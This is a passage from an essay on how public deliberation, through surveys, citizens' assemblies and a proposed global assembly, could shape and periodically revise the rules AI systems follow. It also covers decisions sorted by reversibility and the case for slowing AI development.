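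OpenAI had some good reasons to keep the final say. Participants judged each issue in isolation, so they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

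OpenAI called the survey a "first iteration". Seven months later, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentioned continuing investment in this kind of public feedback but no second survey. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the people whose answers had inspired them, and it acknowledges that its methods don't yet capture how principles shift over time.

### A public constitution and a county assembly

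Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023, called Collective Constitutional AI, with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Landemore writes that in some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of Anthropic's standard model. But Anthropic didn't make the experiment a regular practice. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts but without consulting the public.

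In both projects people gave their opinions with little or no discussion. The Snohomish assembly gave its members much more time to think. The organizers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and chose a representative group of 40 from those who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but Sanford (2026) puts the number of participants at 29 in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*. Each participant received $500. Over three weekends in May and June they questioned experts, worked in small groups and drafted more than 50 recommendations, of which 35 won the required 80 percent majority.

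Some participants said the process had changed how they thought. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, and came to understand why other people wanted it. Dhruv Raithatha, who has a background in software engineering, had assumed his job was to help the county make the most of AI. He said he had come to consider social and equity issues he hadn't thought about at first. That could be moral growth by the standard of noticing harms one used to overlook, but it could also be mostly new information.

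Members of an assembly can't show moral growth on a subject they aren't allowed to discuss for long, so the question they receive limits what they can change their minds about. One participant, Jessica Rhodes, complained to Sanford that whenever someone raised AI's effect on the environment, the organizers steered the group back to the assigned topic. The organizers replied that they had to focus on the question the council wanted answered.

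None of these three projects seems to have followed the same people over time. Raithatha's new concerns might last for decades or fade by the following spring, as most of the change in views on immigration did after America in One Room. Finding out would be cheap because the organizers have already recruited the participants, which is the expensive part. They could send each member a short yearly questionnaire asking what had changed and why. Without such follow-up, companies and governments are collecting opinions at single moments, and nobody has really tried re-elicitation as a way of guiding an AI.

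### Sorting decisions by what a mistake would cost

How well slow re-elicitation suits a decision depends mainly on how hard a mistake would be to undo and how soon someone has to act.

| Decision | Example | What to do until people have deliberated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, not urgent | Whether a chatbot writes erotica for adults | Keep the present rule and ask people again every year or so |
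| Easy to reverse, urgent | Which tasks county staff may give to an AI they already use | Adopt a provisional rule with an expiry date |
| Hard to reverse, not urgent | Whether to give an AI permanent authority over people | Wait |
| Hard to reverse, urgent | Whether to release a model that could help stop an epidemic but also help someone start one | Take the smallest step that deals with the emergency, within limits people have set beforehand |

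A company can usually change a chatbot's default behavior within months, so the first kind of decision can follow public opinion slowly.

Provisional rules suit the second kind of decision because people are already using the technology and some rule will apply by default. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the Snohomish assembly recommended testing new uses of AI in pilot projects before expanding them. It also recommended that a board of experts, residents and county employees oversee how the county uses AI. Both recommendations allow for the assembly's own answers going out of date.

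An expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a provisional rule. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and the tax still legally expires every year, but Parliament always renews it. A stronger safeguard would let a provisional rule continue only if a new panel had deliberated and approved it.

For decisions that are hard to reverse, it helps to compare the cost of delay with the harm that deliberation might prevent. Suppose a company wants to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Nobody could recall the copies afterwards. Let p be the chance that publishing is a mistake, q the chance that deliberation would reveal the mistake, and H the permanent harm it would do. If each month of delay costs d, then waiting T months is worthwhile when:

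p × q × H > d × T

With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and H = 1,000, the left side is 100. If d is 5 per month, the loss from waiting is 10 for a two-month assembly and 50 for a ten-month one. Both are below 100, so either assembly is worth waiting for. Waiting 25 years for a generation's moral change loses 1,500, so it is worthwhile only if the possible harm, H, is more than 15 times as great.

These numbers are invented, and q isn't really fixed. It probably rises with time, because some mistakes become visible only after people have new experiences. It also depends on who takes part. An assembly of Londoners in 1700 would have had a very low chance of recognizing that slavery was wrong, however often it met. Still, the formula shows why settling other stars can wait much longer than most decisions about medicine. As supporters of the long reflection point out, each year's delay in settling them loses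 so little.

The fourth kind is the hardest because doing nothing may be irreversible too. If an epidemic is spreading, people will die while an assembly meets. Supporters of handoff cite cases like this to argue that people are too slow to make important decisions. But people can deliberate about emergencies before they happen. An assembly could decide in advance what officials or AI systems may do during an epidemic, which measures are never acceptable, and when emergency powers end. Afterwards, another assembly could review whether the officials or systems had stayed within those limits.

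Some decisions look easier to reverse than they are. If a company lets ten-year-olds have AI companions and changes its policy five years later, the children can't relive those years. Small changes can also add up to something hard to reverse, as when cities came to depend on cars. So designers should ask who could reverse a decision and what a series of reversible decisions would add up to.

### Slowing AI development

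If AI changes too quickly for people to deliberate, one answer is to slow it down, and public opinion seems to favor that. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls were worded differently, which probably explains some of the range.

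Many people who build AI want at least the option of slowing it down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development so that safety work and independent oversight could catch up. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea but didn't help work out the details.

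In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) explain why agreement among executives isn't enough. Each company fears that its rivals will keep racing, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation, which helps keep the race between companies going.

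They compare the situation to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. All of them would rather share the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he stops trusting the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag while someone else leaves gets nothing. With two hunters, if one thinks there is a probability r that the other will stay, then:

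value of staying = 4r

value of leaving = 3

He should stay if r is above 0.75. Nobody has to force him, but he needs good evidence about what the other will do.

Landemore and Tang think this evidence requires independent checks on what AI companies are doing and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. But evaluators the companies bring in, who use the companies' own definitions of danger, won't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

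Slower development would make deliberation much easier. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow 2.6-fold during a ten-month assembly instead of sevenfold. Slower development would help much less with moral change that takes a generation, since 25 years would still contain more than 40 doublings.

The proposal depends on everyone preferring a joint slowdown to winning the race. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports. A government that believes this would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down, because it values being ahead more than safety for everyone. Evidence that the winner would also be in danger might change its mind.

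A global assembly would also take time to create. Organizing an assembly for a single county took most of a year, and Connected by Data's campaign for citizen deliberation around the world, *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, was still holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. But delay harms people too, such as patients who die before AI helps researchers find a treatment. Slowing only the riskiest research would reduce that harm, but someone would have to identify which research is riskiest.

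DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation could "slow things down just enough" for decisions to gain legitimacy and account for safety. A government could apply this to individual decisions, for example by requiring companies to wait for an assembly's report before giving AI control of a public service. That would be much easier than slowing the whole industry, but it wouldn't stop AI from becoming more capable in the meantime.

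### Using AI for a first draft

Landemore had already suggested a three-stage plan in case nobody slows down. Each stage could replace the results of the one before. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. Next, people from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI moderators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text.

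Real people would answer the questions in the first stage, so it isn't simulated reflection. But developers could add simulation by having models like those in Leike's proposal predict what people would conclude after discussion. The prediction would serve as a provisional rule until the discussion had happened. Comparing it with people's actual conclusions would then show how accurate such predictions are, which no one knows yet.

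The main objection is that the first draft may contain errors from the models that produce it. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Such errors, or one like that in the simulated Korean debates about nuclear reactors, would do limited damage in the rules for a county's chatbot but could be disastrous in an irreversible decision.

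A draft also influences the people who are supposed to correct it, because they will tend to discuss the issues it contains and overlook what it leaves out. Organizers could test for this by having some assemblies start without seeing the draft and comparing their conclusions with those that started with it.

Landemore hopes that slower deliberation would take over before the draft "hardens into something unexamined". She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. But the United States Constitution didn't guarantee women the vote until 1920, 131 years after it took effect in 1789. People also sometimes treat an early consultation as final. If a world assembly in the early 1970s had concluded that climate change was a problem for the distant future, governments might have quoted it for decades.

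### Accepting the delay

The remaining option is to accept that AI will lag behind people's moral views so that people can change those views for themselves. The AI also loses some efficiency by staying ready to change course. Both drawbacks are often small for decisions that are easy to reverse. People already live under laws that are some years behind public opinion, and generally prefer this to having officials predict what they will think next.

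Those who deliberate are often not the ones harmed by the delay. The woman in the shopping example took six years to change her mind, and during that time hens lived in bad conditions. British voters had plenty of time to reconsider slavery between 1789 and 1833, while people in the Caribbean remained enslaved.

Supporters of computing moral growth in advance can fairly say that a good prediction might have spared those people decades of suffering. But people in 1789 could have learned that enslaved people objected to slavery by listening to them, without a superintelligent AI. An AI that keeps asking people what they value could start with those a decision hurts, and tell everyone else what it learns. For animals and others who can't answer, it could at least report how they live. That might shorten the delay without replacing anyone's judgment with a prediction, but people would still have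 to be willing to listen.
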